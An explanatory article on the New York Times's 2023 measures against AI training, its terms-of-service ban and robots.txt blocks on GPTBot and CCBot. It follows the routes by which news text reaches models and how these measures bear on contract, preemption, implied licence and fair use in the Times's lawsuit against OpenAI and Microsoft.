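# The New York Times's 2023 measures against AI training: its terms of service and its block on GPTBot

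## How news articles reach training sets, and what the crawler block could stop

In August 2023, The New York Times took two measures to keep its journalism out of AI training. It changed its terms of service, which a website's owner treats every user as accepting, to forbid training AI models on its content. It also instructed GPTBot, a program that collects web pages for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stay off its site. The newspaper gave the same instruction to the program that collects pages for Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose free archive of the web many AI developers have used. On December 27, 2023, the Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement. On September 4, 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land, both companies and a group of news organisations asked the court to resolve central questions in the case before any trial.

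GPTBot is only one of several ways that text from a news site can reach a model, so how much the block could stop depends on how the text gets there.

### From a web page to a model

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them. It works through a list of addresses, requesting each page from the site's server as a reader's browser would, saving the page, and adding its links to the list. Search engines build their indexes this way, and the Common Crawl foundation uses a crawler called CCBot to build its archive the same way. The foundation has collected billions of pages a month since 2008, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). Anyone may download the archive, so an AI developer can obtain a newspaper article without sending a request to the newspaper.

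Developers usually filter the archive before training on it. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* describes two common filters. One keeps only pages that resemble a reference set of good writing, which developers have chosen by counting upvotes on sites such as Reddit. The other discards any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. Newspaper prose would probably do well on the first filter.

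OpenAI also scraped the web itself, years before it made the name GPTBot public. For GPT-2, its 2019 model, it built a collection called WebText from 45 million links posted by Reddit users. The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's own list of the sources in WebText, where nytimes.com ranks fifth with 333,160 entries. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI took 22 percent of the training mix from a successor to WebText that held less than 4 percent of the text, which gave its pages far more weight in training than their length alone would have. Common Crawl supplied 60 percent of the mix. The Times, a party to the lawsuit, counts at least 16 million distinct records of its content in Common Crawl and more than 66 million records in all.

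To train a model, a developer runs a large body of text through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the words it predicts are closer to the real ones. After training, the model works without access to the articles it was trained on, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from them.

Retrieval, which the complaint calls grounding, is separate from training. When a user types a question, the software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the question, and the model writes an answer from the combined text without any change to its parameters. An article can therefore be used in an answer soon after a search engine indexes it, even if it has never been in a training set. A rule that keeps the article out of training sets doesn't prevent this use unless it also covers the crawler that fills the search index.

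### What the robots.txt file can express

Site owners address crawlers through robots.txt, a public text file that sits at the top level of a website. Martijn Koster defined the convention in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, later turned it into an internet standard, RFC 9309. Two lines are enough to shut a named crawler out of a whole site. OpenAI published these for GPTBot, and Search Engine Land's *GPTBot* reprinted them:

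```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

An owner who wants to exclude CCBot writes the same pair of lines with that name in the first.

If GPTBot follows the robots.txt standard, it requests the site's robots.txt file before fetching an article from nytimes.com. It looks in the file for a group of rules under its own name, ignoring capitalization. If there is none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, which covers every crawler without a group of its own. If that group is missing too, the crawler may fetch anything. Otherwise, it compares the article's address with each rule in the group. A rule matches when the path part of the address begins with the rule's path, and if several rules match, the longest one applies. Every path on the site begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" matches them all, and GPTBot skips the article without requesting it.

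A crawler may reuse its saved copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a new rule may need a day to take effect. The crawler may visit every page if the server reports that the file doesn't exist, but it must assume a complete ban if a server error prevents it from fetching the file.

In a robots.txt file, a site owner can name a crawler, name a path, and allow or disallow access. The standard has no rule for "index this page but do not train on it", no way to quote a price, and no way to attach terms to a copy once a crawler has made it. Owners can separate uses only where a company runs a different crawler for each. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, and according to the consultancy FT Strategies, 23 of 70 large publishers were blocking GPTBot in July 2026 while leaving OAI-SearchBot some access.

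Crawlers comply with robots.txt voluntarily. Koster and colleagues write that "these rules are not a form of access authorization" and advise owners who need real control to use a security measure such as a login. Crawlers also supply their own names, so the GPTBot rules don't cover a program that sends a different name, or an ordinary browser's, no matter who operates it. The litigation has taken up the separate question of how much weight a court gives to a robots.txt file.

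### The events of 2023

- April: The Times approached Microsoft and OpenAI to raise its concerns about intellectual property. By The New York Times' account it sought an agreement with both commercial terms and "technological guardrails".
- August 3: The Times changed its terms of service. Its robots.txt file had not yet changed, according to The Decoder's *The New York Times is taking steps to stop AI companies*.
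- August 7: OpenAI added GPTBot, with instructions for blocking it, to its online documentation. It made no official announcement, and people in the field noticed the page that Monday, according to ITPro's *OpenAI quietly unveils GPTBot dedicated web crawler*.
- Mid-August: NPR reported, on the word of unnamed sources, that licensing talks with OpenAI had become so contentious that the Times's lawyers were considering a lawsuit. MediaPost's *'The New York Times' Blocks OpenAI Web Crawler* relays the report and identifies payment as the point in dispute.
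- August 17: The Times was blocking GPTBot by this date. Editor & Publisher took it from copies of the robots.txt file in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages.
- December 27: The Times filed its complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft.

The Times could hardly have blocked GPTBot much earlier, because a robots.txt rule aimed at one crawler needs that crawler's name, and no name was published before August 7, 2023. A rule for all crawlers would also have blocked search engines, which the paper depends on for readers. But the models then in use already had their training data. Jones (2023) pointed out in *Major media organizations are putting up “do not enter” signs for ChatGPT* that when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, its training text ran only to September 2021.

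The date of the CCBot block is harder to settle. Editor & Publisher, MediaPost and Jones all covered the GPTBot block that August, but none of them mentions CCBot. The Times could still have been blocking CCBot by then, since the news was OpenAI's new crawler and an older entry in the file might have gone unnoticed.

### Two articles followed through each route

The block affects only future visits by the crawlers it names. Two articles that appear in the complaint, one published before the block and one after, illustrate this limit. In May 2019 the Times published an investigation of predatory loans to New York taxi drivers, part of a series that won a Pulitzer Prize. On October 13, 2023, about eight weeks after the GPTBot block became visible, it published an account of what Hamas had known about Israel's military.

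The October article was off limits to GPTBot from publication, so the crawler never copied it if it followed the rules. The taxi article had been online for four years by then. The New York Times alleges that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, will reproduce large portions of it verbatim "with minimal prompting". If so, the text had entered the training data months before anyone outside OpenAI could block GPTBot by name. The block would stop GPTBot from collecting the page again for a later model, but it would not change GPT-4.

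GPTBot might have contributed little Times text even without the block. OpenAI's original documentation, which Digital Scholarship reproduces, describes a filter that removed sources requiring paywall access. The Times has had a paywall since 2011, but it is metered and generally gives registered users a limited number of free articles. It is unclear from the description whether the filter treated such a site as paywalled.

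CCBot also had four years to save the taxi article, and given the number of duplicate records, it may well have saved it more than once. A later entry in robots.txt only prevents further captures. Whether CCBot could have saved the October article from the Times's site depends on when the Times blocked it, which is uncertain. If the entry was in robots.txt by October 13, 2023, a compliant CCBot never fetched the page from the Times, but if the Times added the entry later, CCBot could have saved the article before then.

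Neither rule reaches older archive copies. A developer who downloaded Common Crawl's files in 2020 can train a new model on the taxi article today without visiting any website. The Internet Archive also stores old pages, and robots.txt did little to restrict it. According to The Intercept (2023), the Archive announced in 2017 that it would stop following such files and would consider exclusion requests by email instead. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, quoting the journalism site Nieman Lab, reports that the Times later confirmed it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, which normally means that the server refuses their requests. At the end of 2025, the Times also added one of them, archive.org_bot, to its robots.txt. A Times spokesperson explained that the Wayback Machine gives unfettered access to Times content, "including by AI companies". The October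 article had been online for about two years when that entry appeared, so the Archive may hold copies of both that article and the taxi article.

The evidence is clearest for the route through Bing's search index. The Times lets search engines crawl its site because they bring it readers, and neither the GPTBot rule nor the CCBot rule applies to Bing's crawler. Microsoft's chatbot, then called Bing Chat, retrieved text from that index. The complaint reproduces an answer in which Bing Chat quoted a long passage from the October article verbatim. The training data for OpenAI's latest model at the time ended in April 2023, six months before the article was published, so the model can hardly have memorised the passage. Bing Chat retrieved it while the GPTBot block was in force. The taxi article could reach a user the same way, whether or not the model had also memorised it. The Times could have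 closed this route by excluding Bing's crawler, but its articles would then have disappeared from Bing's ordinary results.

The block does not cover reposts, because a robots.txt file governs only the site that serves it. If another publication reprints the taxi article under licence, or a forum user pastes in the October one, GPTBot will check that site's file, which may allow everything. An AI firm could also buy articles from a reseller, and would then not need to send its own crawler. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*, reports the allegation that Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, bypasses paywalls and sells scraped articles to AI firms.

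### The request to Common Crawl

Blocking a crawler doesn't remove copies it has already collected, so the Times also asked Common Crawl to take its articles out of the archive. Digital Watch's *The New York Times successfully removed its content from major AI datasets* places the request after the change in the terms of service, but The Atlantic dates it to July 2023. In November 2023, Times spokesman Charlie Stadtlander told Business Insider that the paper was pleased Common Crawl had complied.

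That turned out to be premature. On November 4, 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that the archive still contained Times articles, along with material from Danish publishers who had made a similar request (summarised by Tobitt). Reisner also accused the foundation of appearing to lie to publishers. Its executive director rejected the accusation the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), and named the Times among the organisations whose requests Common Crawl had acted on "to the extent technically possible". According to Skrenta, nobody can edit the foundation's crawl files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. A search that returns "no captures" therefore does not establish that the archive lacks the page.

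Skrenta's explanation implies that old copies stay in the files, as Reisner found. The two sides disagree about whether publishers had reason to believe otherwise, and Stadtlander's 2023 statement suggests that the Times believed otherwise. The technical defence is weaker than it sounds, because an archive can withdraw a file or issue a new version without the disputed pages. That would be expensive at Common Crawl's scale, which seems to be part of the explanation. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, sent a letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it held. Tobitt reports that the letter describes cases in which the foundation first confirmed that it was complying and later blamed the cost of overcoming technical problems. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

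PPC Land's account of Reisner's investigation describes Common Crawl as a supplier of paywalled articles to AI companies, while Skrenta maintains that CCBot does not go behind paywalls or log in anywhere. Both descriptions can be accurate, because some paywalls send the whole article to the browser and then run a script that hides it. A crawler that saves the page but doesn't run the script keeps the full text without going behind the paywall in Skrenta's sense.

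Full deletion would in any case clear only Common Crawl's own shelves, since the foundation cannot recall files that others have downloaded.

### The crawlers that the Times excludes now

The Times has added to the list of crawlers in its robots.txt file since 2023. The file is documented to block GPTBot, CCBot and, since the end of 2025, archive.org_bot. Of these, only GPTBot is run by an AI company. The other two collect pages for archives that AI companies can copy from. The file may well name more AI crawlers, but there is not enough published evidence to compile a complete list. FT Strategies saved the robots.txt files of 70 publishers on July 14, 2026, but it reports totals for each crawler and does not list the Times's entries.

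## The ban on AI training in the terms of service

In August 2023, the Times explicitly banned AI training in its terms of service. Unlike a robots.txt file, terms of service can try to control what people do with a copy. Whether the Times can enforce the ban against a company that never clicked to accept the terms depends on contract law and on a rule in the US Copyright Act that overrides some contract claims.

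### What changed in August 2023

The terms in force before the change are dated December 19, 2022, and the earliest archived copy with the AI wording is dated August 25, 2023. *Terms of Service* (2023), from a website that tracks such documents, shows the two versions side by side. Many of the differences are stylistic, such as "will" in place of "shall" and Arabic numerals in place of Roman ones. The changes relevant to AI training are in sections 2.1 and 4.

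Both versions of section 2.1 limit readers to personal, non-commercial use. In 2023 the Times added that two activities do not count as non-commercial without its written consent: developing any software program, including "training a machine learning or artificial intelligence (AI) system", and giving others archived or cached datasets that contain Times content. Without this addition, a university lab or a nonprofit could have argued that its training was non-commercial. The part about datasets describes Common Crawl's work so closely that the drafters probably had it in mind.

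Section 4 lists prohibited uses. A new item, 4.1(3), forbids using Times content to develop any software program, again with AI training as the example. Read literally, it covers a student who tests a spell checker on an article. It also restricts use of the text no matter how the user obtained it, whereas the older items mostly concern how people access the site and what they take from it.

| Subject | December 19, 2022 | August 25, 2023 | January 20, 2026 |
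|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scraping | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI training | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Forbidden, including fine-tuning |
| Retrieval and grounding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Supplying datasets | Not mentioned | Excluded from non-commercial use | Excluded from non-commercial use |
| Caching and archiving | Only for public search indices | Only for public search indices | Only for search results with links and short snippets not written by AI |
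| robots.txt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Users must obey it; it is not written consent |
| Text and data mining under EU law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Forbidden |

The archived copy is dated August 25, three weeks after the August 3 update reported in TheWrap's *New York Times Moves to Block AI Training From Published Content*. The AI wording seems to have stayed the same between those dates. Digital Scholarship's *The New York Times Prohibits AI Vendors from Devouring Its Content* (2023), posted on August 15, quotes the words on training from section 2.1 exactly as they appear in the archived copy. The scraping clause in TheWrap's article also matches, including the word "use", which the Times had just added. What the Times changed on August 25 is unclear, and it may have been unrelated to AI.

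### The older ban on scraping

The terms that The New York Times (2022) posted in December 2022 already prohibited scraping with "robots, spiders, scripts", as well as caching or archiving content for anyone except a public search engine building its index. In 2023, *The New York Times Forbids the Use of Its Work* reported this correctly, but some coverage, such as CDP Institute's *NYT acts to protect against content scraping*, presented the scraping ban as new.

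The scraping clause is more than four years older than the AI clause. The tracker's *Terms of Service* (2019) shows that it was added between the terms of May 24, 2018 and those of January 3, 2019. Its wording then stayed the same through December 2022. Before 2019 the Times relied on more general language. The terms posted on November 17, 2015 (The New York Times, 2015) have no scraping clause, but they prohibit "copying or storing of any Content for other than personal use" without written permission.

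OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 gives December 2017 as the cut-off for the links in WebText, the model's training set. OpenAI may therefore have copied the Times pages in WebText before the Times had a scraping clause, when only the general ban on copying clearly applied.

By 2023, a company that crawled the Times's site to build a training set was already breaking the rules on scraping, archiving and copying for non-personal use, if the terms bound it at all. The August ban on AI training mattered most for people who had obtained articles without scraping, such as a subscriber who had saved them by hand. It also made it harder to claim that the Times had never objected to training.

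### How the terms grew after 2023

The Times revised its terms again on December 27, 2023, the day it sued. The tracker's *Terms of Service* (2024) shows changes only to contact details, so the broader AI wording came later. By January 20, 2026, when the latest version took effect, the ban covered several more activities.

The largest addition concerns retrieval. The New York Times' *Terms of Service* (2026) forbids using content for "training, fine tuning, or grounding" an AI system, or in retrieval-augmented generation. The 2023 wording covered the development of software, which does not clearly describe Bing Chat looking up an article and quoting it to a user. The 2023 exception for search engines was also broader, since it allowed caching to create search indices and did not limit their use. The 2026 exception covers only indices used to show links and "short, non-AI synthesized snippets".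 Microsoft could have cited the old exception to defend Bing's index, but the new one would not cover an index that also supplies a chatbot.

The Times also added a clause that makes it a breach to ignore robots.txt or the Automated Content Access Protocol, a scheme that publishers devised for stating permissions in machine-readable form. Under a parenthesis in the terms, the Times's robots.txt notice "does not constitute NYT's prior written consent", so even a crawler that the file doesn't exclude needs written permission. Taken literally, the terms require this of ordinary search engines too, because the exception for search engines appears in the caching clause and not in the scraping clause. The Times plainly doesn't want to exclude all search engines, so a defendant could argue that the scraping clause shouldn't be read literally.

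The last addition forbids text and data mining under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which permits such mining unless the rights holder has reserved its rights.

Archived copies give rough dates for these clauses. In *Terms of Service* (2026), the tracker reproduces a Spanish translation dated August 14, 2024, which already has the retrieval wording, the narrower search exception and the Article 4 ban, but lacks the robots.txt clause. The tracker also compares the English terms of March 3, 2025 with those of January 2026 and marks no change in these clauses, so the robots.txt clause is at least as old as March 2025. If the translation matched the English terms then in force, the Times added the robots.txt clause between August 2024 and March 2025.

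The Times changed only the language of its terms of service page, but the tracker's notes suggest that it changed the rules. In August 2026 the tracker captured the Spanish page instead of the English one. *Terms of Service* (2026) lists the robots.txt clause as removed, though it explains that the Spanish text was an older version. When the English page came back, the tracker listed the clause as an expansion of the rules.

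### Whether the terms bind a company that only sends a crawler

A contract requires both sides to agree. A site can show its terms to someone opening an account and record a click accepting them, but a crawler fetches public pages without clicking anything. For visitors who never click to accept, the Times relies on section 1.1, under which anyone who chooses to use the site agrees to the terms, and section 1.3, which treats continued use as acceptance of later changes. Lawyers call this kind of agreement browsewrap.

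US courts enforce browsewrap only if the user had reasonable notice of the terms and then did something that showed assent. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, refused to hold people to a software licence they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button.

A crawler operator that knows the terms is in a weaker position than those users. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio, a web services company, ran a program that queried Register.com's database of domain-name owners every day, and used the results to find customers. Register.com sent its conditions with each reply. Verio argued that it had never agreed to them because they arrived only after the data. The Second Circuit held Verio to the conditions, even though a program made the queries, because Verio admitted knowing them and kept coming back. The court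 compared Verio to a customer at a roadside stand who notices the price of an apple only after biting into it, and who has an excuse on the first day but not after returning for more apples every day.

The Times could make the same argument about OpenAI, but it would need other evidence that people there knew the terms. Register.com put its conditions into every reply, while a news site typically links to its terms from the foot of the page, and a crawler can save those pages without anyone reading the terms. Such evidence should be easy to find for the period after the two companies began talking in April 2023, and harder to find for the years when OpenAI was collecting text for GPT-3.

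In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California ruled for a company that scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in, because it read Meta's terms as governing only account holders' use of the service. The Times's terms are better drafted to cover this kind of scraping, since section 1.1 refers to anyone who uses the site and does not mention an account.

The terms can't bind everyone who trains on Times articles. A developer who downloads Common Crawl's archive has not used the Times's site or agreed to its terms, so item 4.1(3)'s limits on use don't bind that developer. A crawler that obeys the robots.txt block fetches no articles to which the terms could apply. For GPTBot, a contract claim over training would therefore mostly concern visits before the block appeared in mid-August 2023. The AI clause was at most two weeks old by then, so the claim would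 have to rest almost entirely on the 2019 scraping clause.

### Preemption and ML Genius v. Google

Even if the Times proved that OpenAI had agreed to the terms, OpenAI could argue that federal law preempts, or overrides, the contract claim, which arises under state law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim if the work is of a kind that copyright covers, as news articles are, and the right asserted is equivalent to one of the Act's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce a work. To avoid preemption, a claim needs an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim of copyright infringement.

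*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) is the Second Circuit decision that most resembles the Times's situation. Genius runs a website of song lyrics, many of them transcribed by its users. It suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results, so it arranged the straight and curly apostrophes in some songs to spell "red handed" in Morse code. The pattern appeared in Google's results. The copyright in the lyrics belongs to songwriters and publishers, not Genius, so Genius sued for breach of its terms of service, which forbade commercial copying of its content.

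A federal district court dismissed the case in 2020, and the Second Circuit affirmed in March 2022. Genius argued that a contract claim always has an extra element, the defendant's promise. The appeals court declined to treat the promise as enough in every case and looked at what Google had allegedly promised, which was in substance not to copy the lyrics without permission. Copyright law already lets an owner forbid that, so the claim was preempted, and the court did not need to decide whether Google had agreed to the terms. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023, about five weeks before the Times changed its own terms.

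The counterargument comes from *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a Seventh Circuit decision. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM under a licence limited to non-commercial use, and put the listings online for paying customers. The court enforced the licence. It reasoned that copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a contractual right is not equivalent to copyright even if both forbid the same act. Several other appeals courts have taken a similar view.

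This reasoning is persuasive for a negotiated licence, where each side knows what it is giving up, but less so for browsewrap. If every visitor to a public website agrees to its terms by visiting, the terms bind nearly everyone who could copy from it, which makes them hard to distinguish from a right against the world. Fair use, OpenAI's main defence to the copyright claims, is a limit on copyright and does not by itself excuse a breach of contract. If the ban on training is enforceable, the Times could therefore use its terms to prevent training that a court might allow under the Copyright Act.

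Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco relied on a similar concern in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, had sued a scraping company partly for breach of its terms. Alsup dismissed the claims over scraping and selling public posts because he found that X was trying to create a private copyright system that would conflict with the one Congress had enacted. The parallel with the Times is incomplete because the newspaper owns most of its articles, whereas X did not own its users' posts.

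The Times would have some grounds to distinguish *ML Genius*. The decision is a summary order, which is not binding precedent in the Second Circuit. Ten years earlier, in *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal*, the same court had allowed a contract claim because the defendant had allegedly promised to pay for an idea for a television series, and copyright law contains no promise to pay. The Times's terms set no price, so that argument appears unavailable. A better argument would rely on item 4.1(3), which restricts the purpose for which content is used. The Copyright Act gives owners no general right over "use", and a promise not to develop software with an article is arguably different from a promise not to copy it. OpenAI would reply that nobody can train a model on an article without copying it first. The Times's argument would be even weaker for the scraping and archiving clauses, because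 the copying itself breaches them. The clause against overloading the Times's servers would probably survive preemption, but it has little to do with training.

### Why the Times sued for infringement instead

The December 2023 complaint has seven counts, none of them for breach of contract. They cover direct and secondary copyright infringement, the removal of copyright notices, unfair competition by misappropriation, and trademark dilution.

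Preemption is the most likely reason for that choice, though this is an inference. The risk seems to have been real, because in April 2025 Sidney Stein, the New York judge hearing the case, dismissed the misappropriation count, which also rested on state law, as preempted. The Times also needed a contract claim less than Genius did, because it owns the copyright in its journalism and can seek statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. Reddit, which does not own what its users post, sued Anthropic in 2025 for breach of its user agreement and made no copyright claim. Canadian news publishers, who own their articles and are not subject to section 301, sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024 for both copyright infringement and breach of their terms.

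The terms may also have deterred the Times from bringing a contract claim. Since December 2022 they have required private arbitration for most disputes. The tracker's *Terms of Service* (2023) shows that the clause exempts statutory and common law claims "related to intellectual property", and that a court decides which claims qualify. A contract claim over AI training might or might not be exempt, so the Times might have had to argue about its own arbitration clause before it reached the merits.

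The December 2022 terms also require anyone with a claim related to the use of the site to file it within one year. A contract claim filed in December 2023 would therefore have been too late for any breach before December 2022, including the collection of the training data for GPT-3. OpenAI might also have tried to apply the one-year deadline to the copyright claims, for which federal law allows three years. It could do so only if it had accepted the terms, which the Times would have had to prove to sue for breach of contract.

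## How the measures have been used in court

The Times has not sued OpenAI or Microsoft for breaking its terms of service or for ignoring its crawler block. In its lawsuit against the two companies, the measures serve mainly as evidence of what the Times had permitted and what the companies knew. But the Times also accuses OpenAI of unlawfully removing the newspaper's terms of use from copies of its articles. OpenAI has relied on the crawler block more in its arguments than the Times has.

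### What the Times pleads

The New York Times says in its complaint that it lets search engines index its site but "has never given permission to any entity, including Defendants" to use its content for generative AI. It adds that commercial users of its journalism should first ask for a licence, and that large technology companies pay it for narrowly defined uses. The Times needs to distinguish indexing from AI use because it leaves its pages open to Bing's crawler, and OpenAI could otherwise treat that access as general permission to copy them.

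The Times argues that the infringement was wilful because the defendants had notice. It alleges that every page they copied carried a copyright notice and a link to its terms of service. A finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. As with a contract claim, a link at the foot of a page is fairly weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. The talks that began in April 2023 gave much clearer notice, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then. OpenAI can also argue that it believed training was fair use, and a company that reasonably believes this does not become a wilful infringer merely because the owner objects.

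The Times also cites its terms in a claim under section 1202(b) of the copyright statute, which forbids intentionally removing "copyright management information" with reason to know that doing so will help or hide infringement. This information includes a work's title, author and terms of use. According to the Times, OpenAI built WebText with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that keep the main text of a page and discard the footer, where the Times links to its terms. Judge Stein dismissed an earlier version of this claim in April 2025 but allowed the Times to plead it again, which it did.

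OpenAI replies that its scripts were meant to turn web code into readable text, and that any loss of notices was incidental. It relies on *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a 2026 decision in which the Second Circuit ruled for Shutterstock, which had stripped the metadata from all uploaded images, mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal details. If the Times wins on this claim, its terms will have had a legal effect without any contract. However, the links in WebText predate the Times's clauses on scraping and AI, so the ruling would concern earlier versions of the terms.

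The redacted public version of the complaint does not appear to mention GPTBot, robots.txt or the August 2023 change to the terms, probably because OpenAI had collected most of the disputed training data before that month. In an *Opinion & Order* of December 15 in a related case brought by the publisher Ziff Davis, Stein (2025) put on hold the claims about nine newer models, from o1 to GPT-5, that were not yet part of the combined proceedings. OpenAI released all nine more than a year after the Times blocked GPTBot, so the models for which the block would matter most were outside the litigation.

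The Times proposed an amended complaint on June 25, 2026, but did not use it to add the 2023 measures. According to Mealey's *News Plaintiffs Ask To Amend Contributory Copyright Claims Against Microsoft* (2026), the publishers wanted to drop some claims of contributory infringement and revise others after a recent Supreme Court decision.

### OpenAI's account of the opt-out

On January 8, 2024, OpenAI answered the lawsuit in a post called "OpenAI and journalism". It described training on public web material as fair use, but said it still gave publishers a simple way to opt out, which the Times had adopted in August 2023. OpenAI's page on the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, also says that the company pioneered ways for organisations to express their preferences about its crawlers.

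The statement about August 2023 is accurate, but it does not address the Times's main complaint, which concerns articles that OpenAI already had. The post also makes it hard for OpenAI to deny knowing that the Times objected to the collection of its articles for training. If OpenAI later trained a model on Times articles from another source, such as a new Common Crawl release, the Times could cite the post as evidence of notice.

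### Implied licence

A court can infer permission from an owner's conduct even if the owner never expressly granted it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on September 4, claims such an implied licence only for Browse, the ChatGPT feature that looks up web pages while answering a user. OpenAI defends its training as fair use.

Browse requests pages under the name ChatGPT-User, which a site can block separately from GPTBot. OpenAI announced the name in March 2023 and explained how to block it. PPC Land reports from the court papers that Times employees discussed the announcement on April 1, nine days after it appeared. The Times waited nearly a year to block ChatGPT-User, and in April 2024 it added a hard block at the server. OpenAI argues that the Times knew how to refuse and chose not to, so any copies Browse made before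 the block had the Times's permission.

The GPTBot block gives this argument some support. The Times was blocking GPTBot within ten days of learning its name, yet it apparently left ChatGPT-User unblocked for months afterwards, which could look deliberate. But the Times was objecting in other ways throughout that period. It raised concerns with OpenAI in April 2023, its terms already prohibited scraping, and in December it sued over Browse, among other products. If the Times blocked ChatGPT-User only in early 2024, as "nearly a year" suggests, OpenAI is claiming permission for weeks when the Times was suing it over Browse.

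OpenAI's main precedent is *Field v. Google* (2006). Blake Field, a lawyer, posted stories on his website and sued Google for offering cached copies of them. He knew a tag in his pages would have prevented this and chose not to use it, so a federal court in Nevada found an implied licence. OpenAI also cites *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), which is less helpful to it. The court accepted the same reasoning for copies made before the lawsuit, but let the claim proceed for use that continued afterwards, because suing may revoke an implied licence.

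By contrast, in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a court in the Times's own district rejected an argument by Meltwater, a news-monitoring company, that sites without a robots.txt restriction had consented to its copying. It did so partly because the argument would have made owners responsible for preventing unauthorised use. The court also believed that robots.txt could not distinguish between the uses a crawler might make of a page. OpenAI responds that Meltwater offered no expert evidence on robots.txt, and that publishers can now make that distinction because OpenAI's crawlers have separate names.

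This answer is reasonable for ChatGPT-User, which has one main purpose. But it does not address the court's concern about shifting the burden to owners, and it is of little use for most of the other ways OpenAI obtained Times text.

| How OpenAI obtained the text | When the Times could first refuse by crawler name | When the Times did so |
|---|---|---|
| Its own scraping for WebText | No published name | Not applicable |
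| Common Crawl's archive | Before GPT-3, by naming CCBot | Date uncertain |
| GPTBot | August 7, 2023 | By August 17, 2023 |
| ChatGPT-User, for Browse | March 2023 | Nearly a year later |
| Bing's search results, for Browse | At any time, but only by leaving Bing | Still allows Bing |

The last row considerably weakens OpenAI's argument. By OpenAI's own count, over 96 percent of the Browse copies that the publishers call infringing were short snippets from Bing's search results, and OpenAI never requested the underlying pages. Blocking ChatGPT-User would not have stopped those copies, so the Times's failure to block it is little evidence that the Times consented to them. OpenAI would have to argue that permission to appear in Bing's results also covers a chatbot's use of those results, which the Times says it never allowed.

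The delay in blocking CCBot would be OpenAI's best evidence of consent to training, because Common Crawl supplied most of the training mix for GPT-3. But many kinds of users download that archive, so even if the Times was content for Common Crawl to store its pages, it had not necessarily agreed to let a company build a commercial model from them.

Defendants in copyright cases often plead acquiescence and failure to mitigate. Acquiescence requires the owner to have signalled consent, and from April 2023 the Times was signalling the opposite. For earlier years, OpenAI would have little evidence of consent except the Times's silence. Failure to mitigate means that the owner could have limited its losses and did not. The Times could not have blocked GPTBot much sooner than it did, so this defence would have to rely on CCBot or ChatGPT-User. It might not reduce statutory damages much, because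 these do not depend on proof of actual loss. In *Energy Intelligence Group v. Kayne Anderson* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that failure to mitigate is not an absolute defence to statutory damages.

### Why a refusal does not defeat fair use

Fair use allows copying without permission, so a copyright owner cannot defeat it just by refusing permission. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had released a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused its request for permission. The Supreme Court held that the refusal did not count against a finding of fair use. On that reasoning, the Times's terms and its GPTBot block can show that OpenAI lacked permission, but a court must still decide whether OpenAI needed permission.

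The measures could matter indirectly under the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the work. The Times argues that it sells licences and that OpenAI took without paying what others buy. Its terms and its block fit that argument, although signed licences are much better evidence of a market. In 2025, two federal judges in California declined to count lost fees for AI training as this kind of harm, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), however, the Second Circuit counted lost fees for photocopying journal articles because a workable market for those licences existed. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead of the recent lower court rulings.

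OpenAI cites the opt-out in its own favor under the same factor, arguing that publishers who feared harm from Browse could have blocked it with robots.txt or at the server. This argument has some force for visits by ChatGPT-User, but again not for snippets from Bing.

### When the Times knew

A copyright owner has three years to sue. In the Second Circuit, the period starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the direct infringement claims over its conduct in 2019 and 2020 because they were filed too late. Dismissal would have removed the collection of much of the early training data from the case.

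The parties disagree about what the Times knew. The Times says in its *Complaint* (2023) that it objected after discovering that the defendants were using its content. OpenAI has a fairly good reply for GPT-2, because in 2019 it published the list of WebText sources that the Times now cites against it. A publisher looking for the list could have found it more than three years before the lawsuit. It is harder to say whether ordinary diligence required the Times to look, since few publishers were studying language model documentation in 2019.

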